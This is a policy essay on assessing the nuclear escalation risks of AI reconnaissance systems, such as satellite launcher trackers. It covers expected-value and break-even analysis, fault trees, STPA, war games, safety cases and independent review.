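*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines eight features of surveillance tools that can increase the risk of escalation and names the dominant ones for each of 28 technologies. The table applies all eight to an AI system that analyses satellite images and to an autonomous underwater drone that waits near a submarine base. Entries marked "Main risk" are the study's own ratings, and the others follow from its definitions.

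| Feature | Meaning | AI image analysis | Underwater drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Anticipates an adversary's actions | Main risk | Slightly |
| Preemptive | Allows action before the adversary completes its plan | Only if the results arrive in time to act | Main risk |
| Action-enabling | Creates new military options | Yes, if it supplies coordinates | Yes, if it can follow a submarine |
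| Intrusive | Enters territory, waters, airspace or networks | No | Main risk |
| Destructive | Disables or degrades a system | No | No |
| Clandestine | Depends on secrecy and does harm if revealed | Partly | Yes |
| Vulnerable | An adversary can deny its use | Main risk | Yes |
| Dual-use | Serves conventional and nuclear missions | Yes | Yes |

The drone's presence alone can cause an incident. If the base houses both conventional and nuclear-armed submarines, the state that finds the drone can't tell which ones it was following. The CSIS study describes a similar sequence in which State A sends a high-altitude drone over State B, which may see the flight as an act of war or as preparation for one. State B shoots it down, and State A must then accept the loss or escalate.

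Image-analysis software runs in a data centre at home, so an adversary has nothing to shoot down or capture. The danger comes from what the software's owner learns. If the software predicts that missiles are about to leave their base, the owner may feel pressure to act before they go. An adversary that knows of the software may feel pressure to use its missiles before it loses them.

Rating the software by itself makes it look safer than it is. The CSIS study lists radar imaging and constellations of small satellites separately, and rates both as preemptive and dual-use. A working launcher tracker combines all three, so an assessor should rate them together. The study also does not weight the features. It acknowledges that decision-makers with little information about an adversary tend to look for clear boundaries, such as borders, which may reflect Western assumptions. A government that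 relied on such boundaries would worry a lot about the drone and too little about the satellites.

### Does the watched state react to AI, or to everything else?

China's build-up has several probable causes. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe concern about advanced US conventional forces as "one of the factors", and expect those forces to become more autonomous. AI reconnaissance is only part of that factor, so most of the build-up would probably continue even if the United States cancelled a new reconnaissance tool. An assessor who blamed the tool for the whole build-up would greatly exaggerate its harm. For the same reason, giving up a single tool might bring little restraint from China in return.

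Surveillance can also calm a crisis, for example by showing that an adversary's launchers are still in their garages. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* warns that leaders who reject a tool as too provocative may lack information when they most need it, which could lead to surprise or miscalculation. This is a good argument against treating all surveillance as harmful. But the watched state benefits only indirectly, if the watching state becomes less likely to attack out of fear, and it has to weigh that benefit against the watching state's greater ability to attack successfully.

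A more basic objection is that a state may never learn what software its adversary uses, and so would have nothing to respond to. Secrecy would remove some of the provocation. In the numerical example, if A hid its tracker, B's threshold for striking first would stay at 85%. But A's would still fall to 40%, and B would have no reason to restore the balance by dispersing its launchers.

An adversary is also unlikely to be completely unaware of AI reconnaissance. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, while nuclear uses have been a lower priority. Officials in Beijing or Moscow can read the same reports. They know that the United States has this kind of software, but they can't see whether anyone is using it to watch their launchers.

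B has to guess how well A can track its missiles. If B mistakenly believes that A has a perfect tracker, it will estimate its cost of striking second at 1.01 when the true figure is 0.89. It may then disperse its missiles or put them on alert in response to a system that does not exist. A would struggle to anticipate this mistake. The CSIS study finds that decision-makers have few tools for understanding how nuclear-armed adversaries perceive surveillance technology, so they fall back on assumptions the adversary may not share.

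## Can the chance and cost of nuclear war be put into the calculation?

An assessor who can only guess how an adversary will react still has to decide how much weight the guess deserves. The formula for this is short. For one year of operation,

Net benefit = *G* − *C* − Δ*p* × *H*,

where *G* is the ordinary gains, such as analysts' time and crews' safety, *C* is the ordinary costs, Δ*p* is the change that the system makes to the yearly chance of nuclear war, and *H* is the harm that the war would do. *H* is enormous on any estimate. Most of the trouble is with Δ*p*.

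### One chance in 100,000

If a launcher-spotting system adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a war that kills 100 million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year. That is probably far more than the system could save by keeping crews out of danger. If the system instead exposes false alarms and so lowers the yearly chance of such a war by the same amount, it saves an expected 1,000 lives a year, and a government would need a strong reason not to deploy it.

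The same system can both lower and raise the risk of nuclear war. If it lowers the annual risk by three in 100,000 by exposing false alarms and raises it by two in 100,000 by frightening the adversary, it saves 1,000 lives a year on average. If the two figures are reversed, it causes 1,000 deaths a year on average. Nobody has measured either effect, and nobody could do so by waiting to see how often war breaks out, because a risk of one in 100,000 a year means one war every 100,000 years on average.

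The sign of Δ*p* may even change during a conflict. *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) lists five decisions leaders might face, from sending a nuclear signal to waging all-out nuclear war, and concludes that the same mix of new technologies could encourage restraint in some scenarios and nuclear use in others. A single Δ*p* therefore averages effects that partly cancel out.

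The formula also treats a tiny chance of 100 million deaths as being as bad as 1,000 certain deaths. Many people would disagree, since a country can survive the loss of 1,000 people a year but might never recover from a nuclear war. And the formula leaves out other wars. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, James Scouras suggests that nuclear weapons may have prevented large conventional wars between the major powers. If so, a system that weakens an adversary's deterrent could make those wars more likely too.

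### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate one part of the existing risk: the chance each year that US or Russian leaders launch missiles because they wrongly believe they are under attack. They used a fault tree, which starts with a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the simplest branch of their tree,

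launches per year = serious false alarms per year × chance that officers take an alarm to the leaders × chance that the leaders launch.

The researchers had good data only for the first term. From 1977 to 1983, US officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about signs of attack from one type of sensor, and either zero or two a year about signs that a second type seemed to confirm. No US alarm is known to have gone further. The researchers knew of one case in either country in which a leader explicitly considered launching, which was Russia's alarm over a Norwegian scientific rocket in 1995.

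They modelled crises separately, because in a crisis leaders might act on a single type of sensor. They put the chance of a US-Russian crisis at between 0 and 6% a year and most likely 2%, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. In a crisis, an alarm becomes dangerous if nobody can explain it before the leaders must decide. If alarms take *y* minutes to explain on average and the leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that an alarm outlasts the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). With five minutes available and an average of two, that chance is about 8%. Software that cut the average to one minute would reduce it to 0.7%, which shows why faster checking could matter so much. (The exponential form is itself an assumption that Barrett and colleagues wanted someone to test.)

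They then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges they thought credible.

| When leaders might believe a false alarm | Median yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first row, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. Some of the inputs are little more than formal expressions of ignorance. For events that had never happened, the researchers started by treating every probability as equally likely, then updated on the record. After *n* occasions without the event, this method gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). If officers had stopped 30 serious alarms, the estimated chance that the next would get through would be one in 32, which sounds reasonable. But if leaders had considered launching once and decided against it, the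 estimated chance that they would launch next time would be one in three, which seems far too high.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they suspect that their figures for crises and nuclear terrorism are also too high. But their model omits many ways a warning system could fail. They advise readers to focus more on ranges and trends than on particular values.

The model has no term for a state's fear that an adversary can see its launchers. An assessor could add one by assuming that this fear makes crises more frequent. If mistaken launches happen only in crises, the risk is roughly proportional to the frequency of crises, so a tracker that raised that frequency by 1% would add about one chance in 10,000 a year to the mean estimate. That is ten times the figure in the opening example, and no expert on Russia could say whether the tracker would make crises more frequent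 by 1%, by 5% or not at all.

### What later work has added

Barrett and Baum became more cautious about giving a number. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) models many more routes to nuclear war but gives no probability, because that would have needed more detailed analysis than one paper could provide. Barrett had noted for RAND in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a method it used consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

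Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, called for detailed modelling of this kind in 2008 and 2011. He still favours it for finding ways to reduce the risk, but now prefers a simpler method for the first estimate. An estimate accurate only to the nearest factor of ten could still be useful. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, Hellman points out, a child born today would have worse than even odds of avoiding one over an 85-year life. If it were 0.01% a year, the chance of a war in that time would be under 1%. A government could use such a rough estimate to decide whether to worry, but not to detect the effect of one reconnaissance system.

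*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a US National Academies study ordered by Congress, similarly concludes that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war and that the policy relevance of an overall figure is unclear. The committee was more positive about narrower questions, and thought that comparing the risks of different options may help a decision-maker more than estimating absolute risks. In Barrett and colleagues' model, for example, the median risk falls by about two thirds if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. That comparison could be roughly right even if the starting figure were badly wrong.

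Another approach is to survey people about the chance of nuclear war. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Asked how various events would change their forecasts, participants gave answers that implied a discovery that missile submarines had become easier to detect would not change the median forecast.

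The survey was too imprecise to show that AI reconnaissance is harmless. An extra risk of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to 0.02 percentage points over 20 years, and hardly anyone who had answered 5% would have bothered to change it to 5.02%.

Forecasts that compare two policies are closer to what an assessor needs. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports an estimated 3.4% chance of a US-Chinese nuclear exchange by 2030 if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region, and 1.1% if it does not. A panel could make the same comparison for a launcher tracker. However, the 2.3-point gap is not all due to the deployment, because the United States would be most likely to send the weapons if relations had already deteriorated, which would raise the risk anyway. An assessor should therefore ask the panel to imagine two worlds that differ only in whether the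 system is deployed.

### How to decide without a reliable probability

Break-even analysis finds the Δ*p* that would cancel the system's other benefits. If its ordinary gains exceed its costs by the equivalent of 20 lives a year, the break-even value is 20 ÷ 100 million, or one chance in five million. The assessor doesn't have to invent a probability, but no expert can tell whether the true figure is above or below one in five million.

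The method works better when it compares one nuclear risk with another. Barrett and colleagues found that about half the risk of a mistaken launch arose in calm periods and half in crises. Suppose new software cuts that risk by 2% at all times but also alarms the adversary, which makes crises more frequent. The two effects cancel out if crises become about 4% more frequent, or about 2% if leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis. These break-even figures are the same whether the total risk is 0.02% or 7% a year. Specialists on the adversary could at least debate sensibly whether crises would increase that much, although the comparison still leaves out deliberate attacks.

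An assessor can also report a range. If Δ*p* is between a reduction of two in 100,000 and an increase of five in 100,000, the result is between 2,000 lives saved and 5,000 lost each year. This is honest but doesn't settle whether to deploy the system, and a sponsor can get the conclusion they want by choosing the range. Sensitivity tests, which vary one input at a time, are more useful because they show which unknowns matter. Barrett and colleagues were very unsure about the chance of nuclear terrorism, but this uncertainty hardly affected their result. The time available for decisions affected it a great deal, so money would be better spent on research into decision time.

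A government might instead choose an option that does tolerably well in many possible futures. The table compares three options in two futures, with invented figures for expected lives saved or lost each year.

| Option | Adversary hardly reacts | Adversary adopts launch on warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full launcher tracker | 1,000 saved | 4,000 lost | 4,000 |
| Tracker that ignores nuclear-capable launchers | 600 saved | 300 lost | 400 |
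| No tracker | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best available result in the same future. The limited tracker has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the best average result if the chance that the adversary adopts launch on warning is between about 10% and 67%, so the government needs only a rough idea of that chance. The weakness of this method is that its result depends on which futures someone chooses to list. Adding one in which the adversary strikes at once would make "no tracker" look best, while adding one in which the tracker exposes a false alarm would strengthen the case for the tracker.

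### Risk limits and precaution

Engineers often work to a fixed limit. The National Academies describe a US rule that if an accident sets off a warhead's explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. A fixed limit is hard to relax under pressure, and officials can set it before anyone favours a particular system.

Whether a system passes can depend on the limit chosen. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than one death a year per 10,000 people. The system in the opening example has an expected loss of 1,000 lives a year among eight billion people, or one in eight million. It would easily meet that limit but fail Starr's stricter design target of one in 100 million.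 Both limits apply to the risk to an individual, but a limit on the chance of any single event that kills millions would fit nuclear war better.

Khlaaf and West want elected representatives and regulators to set such limits for military AI. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision and have used talk of an arms race to justify weaker standards. Their argument about who should decide is convincing, but even a legitimate limit needs a measurement of the risk to compare with it. Nobody can test how a foreign leader will react to a tracker the way weapons engineers test explosives and fuses. Limits on false-alarm rates would be easier to enforce, but would not cover the danger from a tracker that works well.

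The precautionary principle allows a government to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that "there may be no better case" for it than AI in nuclear operations. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, so he is not hostile to military AI. He argues that no model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis, and that exercises are essential but insufficient. Trial and error is a poor way to learn in this setting because there may be no chance to correct the first serious mistake.

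In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, Avin and Amadae (2019) come close to the same position. They would keep machine learning out of nuclear reconnaissance altogether. For conventional reconnaissance entangled with nuclear forces, they recommend severe restrictions or, "at a minimum", a cost-benefit analysis and a comprehensive risk assessment. They focus mainly on the security of the deploying state's own systems and say much less about the fears of the state under surveillance.

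The standard objection to precaution is that it ignores the risks of not deploying. Refusing a system that would have exposed a false alarm also risks nuclear war, so a rule against every choice that might lead to catastrophe would forbid both deploying the system and leaving it out. The objection refutes this crude version of the precautionary principle, but it is weaker against a version that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take an irreversible step. Shanahan also lists better early warning and arms control monitoring among the possible stabilising uses of AI, and wants prohibitions only where thorough study finds that the combined effects are bad enough. On that view, a government could approve a tool for checking alarms quickly and demand much stronger evidence for one that continuously tracks launchers.

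### Whose losses count?

*H* depends on whose deaths the assessor includes. Suppose that of the 100 million dead, 30 million live in the deploying state, 30 million in the adversary's country and 40 million elsewhere. At one chance in 100,000 a year, the expected loss is 300 lives a year if the assessor counts only the deploying state's citizens, and 1,000 if everyone counts. If the system's other benefits were equivalent to saving 500 lives a year, they would exceed the first figure but not the second.

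The number of victims elsewhere could be larger. Barrett and colleagues note that a war between the United States and Russia could severely reduce food production for years. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, may kill more people worldwide than the direct effects of the weapons. The National Academies list these climatic effects among those not yet well understood, so *H* also has a wide range. *H* is larger still if the assessor counts the people who would never be born after a collapse of civilisation.

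People in neutral countries would share the risk of the tracker without getting its benefits or having any say in its use, which is a good reason to count harm to them in full. A defence ministry that gave foreign lives equal weight would be unusual, since governments answer to their own citizens. But even a government that puts its citizens first when it distributes benefits has reason to count this harm in full, because exposing foreigners to danger is different from declining to help them.

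Deciding how to count the deaths of the adversary's citizens is harder, because nuclear deterrence consists of threatening to kill them. Kent's stability index counts damage to the adversary as a gain. An assessor who used Kent's costs in one part of the analysis and a global death toll in another would count the same deaths as both a gain and a loss. The simplest remedy is to publish both the national and global totals and let the responsible official defend the choice between them.

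### When is it worth waiting?

A government that can't estimate Δ*p* today might learn more about it in a year. Suppose a tracker would last ten years. There is a 90% chance that it is harmless and saves 500 expected lives a year, and a 10% chance that it provokes the adversary and causes 2,000 expected deaths a year. Once provoked, the adversary stays provoked even if the government switches the tracker off. A one-year study would reveal which case is true.

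- **Deploy now**
  - 90%: harmless, ten years of benefit, 5,000 lives saved
  - 10%: provocative, ten years of harm, 20,000 lives lost
  - Average: 2,500 lives saved
- **Study for a year, then decide**
  - 90%: harmless, nine years of benefit, 4,500 lives saved
  - 10%: provocative, never deployed, no lives saved or lost
  - Average: 4,050 lives saved

Waiting saves 1,550 more lives on average than deploying now, even though deploying now also has a positive average result. The delay loses 450 lives on average but avoids an expected loss of 2,000.

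If the study never mislabels a harmless tracker as provocative, it is worth the delay as long as it has at least a 14% chance of identifying a provocative one.

Waiting loses its advantage if the harm is reversible. Suppose the adversary would relax as soon as the government withdrew the tracker, and the government would learn as much from a year of use as from a year of study. Deploying now and withdrawing if necessary would then save 4,300 lives on average, slightly more than waiting. Waiting also becomes more harmful if the system prevents false alarms, because each year without it carries the risk that it would have removed.

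Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on what the government could learn in a year. Trials can measure how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but they reveal almost nothing about how Beijing or Moscow would respond, and a government that keeps the tracker secret can't ask them. The government might recognise a provocative tracker more than 14% of the time if it held war games with regional specialists, or talked with the adversary about this type of system in general. If it plans only more accuracy tests, it would lose a year's benefit for little in return, because its estimate of the adversary's reaction would not improve.

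## What should a comprehensive assessment contain?

A full assessment of an AI system, such as one that tracks missile launchers, has eleven steps, which run from defining the system to deciding what would make the findings out of date. Before the work starts, the government should agree which results at each step would stop or restrict the project. Published proposals cover testing and human oversight fairly well. They are weaker on how the watched state would react, and on tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

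| Step | Question | Method and evidence | Stop or restrict if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the system | What may it do, where and for whom? | Written list of permitted and forbidden uses; proof that the software enforces it | Users can get round the limits |
| 2. Map connections | Which nuclear forces can it observe, and who receives its output? | Data-flow diagram, checked against network logs | A link to targeting or nuclear warning has no owner or no stated purpose |
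| 3. Choose alternatives | What else would meet the need? | Trial against present practice and the best other option | A less provocative option does nearly as well |
| 4. Identify hazards | How could it do harm, even by working well? | Fault trees and systems-theoretic process analysis | A serious hazard has no safeguard |
| 5. Test performance | How often is it wrong in crisis conditions? | Trials on new data, with tired users and an active opponent | Errors exceed limits fixed before the trial |
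| 6. Model the adversary | What would the watched state believe and do? | War games, regional specialists, past behaviour | A plausible reaction would cancel the benefit |
| 7. Examine combinations | What can it do, or get wrong, together with other tools? | Register of tools; planted errors | It completes an ability to disarm, or a planted error reaches leaders unchecked |
| 8. Apply safeguards | Which measures reduce the hazards? | Exercises under time pressure | Staff bypass a safeguard when they are in a hurry |
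| 9. State residual risk | What risk remains, and who accepts it? | Safety case, with ranges and dissents | No official responsible for nuclear policy will sign |
| 10. Obtain independent review | Do people with no stake in the project agree? | Cleared reviewers with the raw results | Reviewers lack access, or a major objection has no answer |
| 11. Set triggers | What would make the findings out of date? | Usage logs, incident records, warning signs | Nobody could detect the change or switch the tool off |

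### What existing proposals contain and omit

The Federation of American Scientists wrote its framework for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and for the upkeep of the warhead stockpile. It proposes testing how often a model invents content when it works on realistic data, how operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and how well the model and its operators withstand known attacks. The Federation acknowledges that AI able to track other countries' nuclear forces could set off an arms race, but none of these tests would detect that danger, because a model that is excellent at tracking launchers could pass them all.

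*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises commanders on decision-support software for wartime operations. Its criteria include whether a system has a clear scope, whether its training data justify its conclusions, and how well people and machine work together. These criteria suit a tool for tracking launchers, but the brief excludes tools for situational awareness in peacetime, when such a tracker would be used most. It also has no step for assessing how an opponent would see the tool.

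Durkalec and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied nuclear decisions more broadly, not just NC3. Their grid lists the five decisions leaders might face against six things that new technology can affect, such as leaders' understanding of the situation, their ability to deliberate and the risk of escalation. Its 30 cells make a good checklist, but the grid doesn't define a passing result, and the researchers warn that no analysis can fully anticipate how several new technologies will interact.

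Two other studies come closer to reconnaissance. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, proposes judging risk by the technology's attributes, its role within or next to NC3, and the degree of human control and backup. Systems next to NC3 include intelligence platforms whose errors could affect nuclear decisions. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, give the fullest account of how linked AI systems could fail together. They leave out arms racing, nuclear terrorism and proliferation on the grounds that these "intersect with AI only obliquely", but arms racing is one of the main harms from a launcher tracker.

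The most important addition for reconnaissance outside NC3 is therefore the adversary's view. Assessors also need to cover networks that belong to other offices, and peacetime, when states decide how many weapons to build.

### Uses, connections and alternatives

An assessor can define a system's permitted uses with the distinction that Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI draw between software that describes a situation, software that predicts events and software that recommends actions. A label such as "AI for image analysis" is too broad, because it covers both a program that counts tanks at a depot and one that forecasts when a missile brigade will leave its base. The launcher-spotting system might be allowed to describe what stands at named conventional bases, but not to predict departures or recommend where to send a drone. The software itself should enforce these limits because, as Probasco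 and colleagues point out, chatbots seem so capable that operators will probably use them for tasks nobody has tested.

The map of connections has to cover what the system can observe and where its output goes. Tracing the output is harder, because a report may pass through several networks before anyone acts on it. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, uses a system called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, according to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). The Pentagon also plans to join its forces' sensors and commanders in one network. Integrating nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is one of the plan's five lines of effort, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control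 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A tool that has no link to nuclear command when it is approved could acquire one when somebody connects two networks, so someone must be responsible for keeping the map current.

The alternatives should include weaker versions of the same tool. A system that released launcher positions only after two days would still show how many launchers an adversary has and how often their crews train, but the positions would be of little use for targeting. The delay would do more to prevent hasty use by the owner's staff than to reassure the adversary, who couldn't verify it.

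### Finding the hazards

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to work backwards from a mistaken nuclear launch. An assessor can use the same method for a smaller event, such as a false report to a commander that a missile brigade has left its base. The report gets through only if the software wrongly finds the garages empty, an analyst misses the mistake and a second sensor fails to contradict the finding. Suppose the chances of these errors are 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, and the errors are independent. One check in 10,000 then produces a false report. An armed force that checks 20 bases every day makes 7,300 checks a year and should expect a false report about every 16 months.

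A fault tree traces failures, but harm can also occur when nothing fails. For example, the software may correctly report that the brigade has left, and the commander may sensibly send a drone to look for it, but the other side may mistake the drone for the start of an attack. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment rely on assumptions that no longer cover all the causes of accidents.

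Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such cases. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. For each order in the diagram, they ask what harm could follow if somebody gave it, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, kept it in force too long, or ended it too soon. Lastly, they look for reasons why a sensible person or a working machine might do that. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the full procedure in *STPA Handbook*.

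In the reconnaissance example, the order is to send a drone after the missing launchers. Sending it during a crisis could look like preparation for a strike, but without the flight the commander might assume the worst. The analysts would then ask why an officer might send the drone at a bad moment. They might find that the software marks every unexplained departure as urgent because its designers had peacetime in mind, when a drone flight provokes less alarm.

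The US Missile Defense Agency has used this kind of analysis on the US missile defence system, which joins parts that began as independent projects (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006, *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*). According to slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university, the system had already undergone standard hazard analysis, but two people found so many further flaws in three months that the agency delayed deployment for six months to fix them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

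Both accounts come from people who recommend the method, and neither shows what the same engineers would have found in the same time with another method. Still, a few months' work by two people costs very little compared with a reconnaissance programme.

STPA's main weakness is that it lists scenarios without probabilities, so the assessor has to judge which ones matter. The list also depends on what the analysts include in the diagram. If the diagram stops at the commander, it will miss the harm that matters most here. It should also include the adversary's sensor operators, commanders and leaders, who all act on what they can see.

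### Testing the software and its users

Most data about a nuclear-armed adversary come from peacetime. McDonnell and colleagues warn that AI trained on such data may misread the same action in a crisis. A missile brigade that uses familiar garages and radios in training might abandon both before a war.

Assessors can partly make up for this by using their own vehicles. In adversarial testing, a red team plays the opponent and tries to defeat the system. For the launcher-spotting model, the team might get ten launcher-sized lorries, camouflage nets, a month to prepare and a similar model to practise on. The assessors would then count how many of the ten lorries the software found, and how many empty patches of forest it flagged.

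Red-teaming can prove that a tool has a weakness, but finding none is only weak evidence that the tool is safe, since a real adversary may try something else. The Federation of American Scientists asks for tests against "known attacks", but these can't cover a method that an adversary is keeping secret for use in a war. Assessors should therefore use the results to restrict a tool more readily than to approve it. They should also plant false detections among the real ones during a night shift and count how many the analysts catch.

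The assessors have to set the acceptable error rates before they see any results. Otherwise, a sponsor who learns that the software misses 12% of launchers can find reasons to accept that rate.

### Modelling the adversary's view

Assessors need to establish what a watched state would learn about the system before they ask how it would respond. Its intelligence services might see new satellites, read a budget document or hear of a contract, but they would not see the software's accuracy scores. Specialists on that state can use this partial information to fill in the Livermore grid from its perspective, and the sponsor can fill it in from the deploying state's. The sponsor might write that the tracker improves its own leaders' understanding of a crisis, while the specialists might write that the watched state's leaders would expect to lose their missiles. The assessment should keep both entries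 rather than average them.

Durkalec and colleagues recommend war games, including some with both officials and outside experts. In the reconnaissance example, a Blue team owns launchers, drones and satellites, and a Red team owns the nuclear missiles under surveillance. In half the games, Red hears that Blue has bought an AI tracker. The assessors compare how often Red disperses its missiles, puts them on alert or attacks a satellite in the two sets of games.

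Such games are usually too few to measure a small effect. Suppose Red goes on alert in six of ten games with the tracker and in four of ten without it. If the tracker made no difference and Red had a 50% probability of going on alert in each game, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time. A gap as large as nine games to three would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. War games are better for discovering reactions that nobody had considered than for estimating how likely those reactions are.

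A wargame's results also depend on who plays Red, the adversary. American officers playing Russian generals may only show what American officers would do. Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 study in which the models often chose more escalatory options than human players. Newer models may behave differently, but playing more games would not correct any bias and would only make the results look more precise. Probasco and colleagues add that hardly anyone has adequately validated military models that go beyond physics.

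The rule for stopping needs care, because some adversary might always react badly to something. A reasonable rule would restrict the tool if several specialists independently described the same harmful reaction and could cite similar past behaviour. The sponsor could then remove the feature that provokes the reaction, such as forecasts of departures, and the assessors could rerun the games.

### Harmless alone, dangerous together

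Suppose a mobile launcher could be anywhere in a patrol area of 10,000 square kilometres. One tool uses old satellite images to identify where launchers go, another locates radio signals, and a third analyses the movements of fuel tankers. Each tool alone rules out 90% of the area, which leaves 1,000 square kilometres to search. If the tools rule out ground independently, the three together leave only 10 square kilometres. Separate assessments of the three tools could each correctly conclude that the tool did not endanger the launcher, even if the combination did.

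The assessor has to compare the combined effect of the new tool and the state's existing tools with a total limit, because limits on individual tools don't stop small increases from adding up. If a rule exempted any tool that raised the chance of finding a launcher by less than two percentage points, twenty exempt tools could raise it by nearly 40 points. Allies' tools should count too, since the watched state will probably count them.

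Nobody can test every combination of tools, since even ten tools have 1,013 combinations of two or more. But an attack on a launcher needs all six steps, from detection to a confirmed strike. Durkalec and colleagues note that a combination of technologies can become useless if one element is missing. By the same logic, a modest tool can make a combination dangerous by supplying the missing element. A central register could list which steps each existing tool performs, and the assessor could check which gap a new tool would fill. Software that sends coordinates to a missile unit faster might matter more than a better image classifier.

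Errors can also combine. In one of McDonnell and colleagues' examples, an AI gives too much weight to routine changes in an adversary's nuclear movements. Its output goes to a second AI that provides strategic warning to leaders, who then decide whether to use nuclear weapons based on a false picture. Testing each AI separately might not reveal the problem. Assessors could instead plant 100 false departures in the satellite data during an exercise and follow them through the chain. They would record how many reached the commander's summary, and how many of those had lost the original warning that the detection was uncertain.

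Agencies using different software may also reach contradictory conclusions about the same crisis, which Durkalec and colleagues think could confuse or paralyse leaders. Leaders and their staff need to practise handling such disagreements before a crisis. Making the programs agree is not necessarily the remedy, because a disagreement may be the only sign that one of them is wrong.

### Safeguards and the safety case

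Some safeguards limit when a tool may operate. Probasco and colleagues cite a US Navy gun that can fire by itself, but only in a mode that crews may use under strict conditions. A launcher tracker could also have a crisis mode that turns off forecasts of departures. Commanders would want those forecasts most in a crisis, so the assessors should run an exercise to check whether staff keep the crisis mode on.

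Simple physical safeguards are easier to trust. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson credits very conservative engineering with keeping false alarms in nuclear command from leading to a loss for 50 years, and warns against fashionable, untrustworthy techniques. By that standard, having no data link between the tracker and any weapon is better than having one with a software filter.

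Saltini proposes that AI should be integrated only if its failure would never have catastrophic consequences. Assessors can apply this threshold by assuming the worst possible output and checking what would stop it from affecting a nuclear decision. If the only safeguard is an analyst who relies on the same software, the tool fails the test. Assessors cannot prove that a failure will never be catastrophic, but they can identify tools whose errors nothing would stop. The test should also cover accurate output, such as a correct list of every launcher's position.

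A safety case collects the results in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. For the launcher-spotting system, the main claim might be that nobody will strike a launcher based on the software's output alone. Supporting claims would be that the software cannot send coordinates to weapons, that a second analyst always checks the original image, and that this check still works when analysts are under pressure. Each claim needs evidence, such as a network inspection or the results of an exercise.

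The people who write a safety case normally want to deploy the system, and this is its usual weakness. A safety case can also be no better than the list of hazards it is based on. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* makes the strong claim that nobody can reach high assurance without a systematic method of finding hazards. At a minimum, readers should be able to see which hazards the writers considered and which they dismissed.

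The safety case should end by stating the residual risk in words the responsible official can understand. "The red team hid three of its ten lorries" is more useful than "moderate risk". Where the residual risk includes nuclear war, the case should give ranges and break-even figures instead of a single probability. The official who signs should have authority over nuclear policy as well as reconnaissance, because the head of a satellite programme has the authority to accept the risk of software failure but not the risk that another state will put its missiles on alert.

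### Who can review secret work?

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, to carry out the risk assessments it proposes. Both have the necessary knowledge and access. But the digital office also exists to speed up the adoption of AI, and Strategic Command would use many of the tools. The framework would include both technical and operational experts, but both reviewers would have something to gain from approval.

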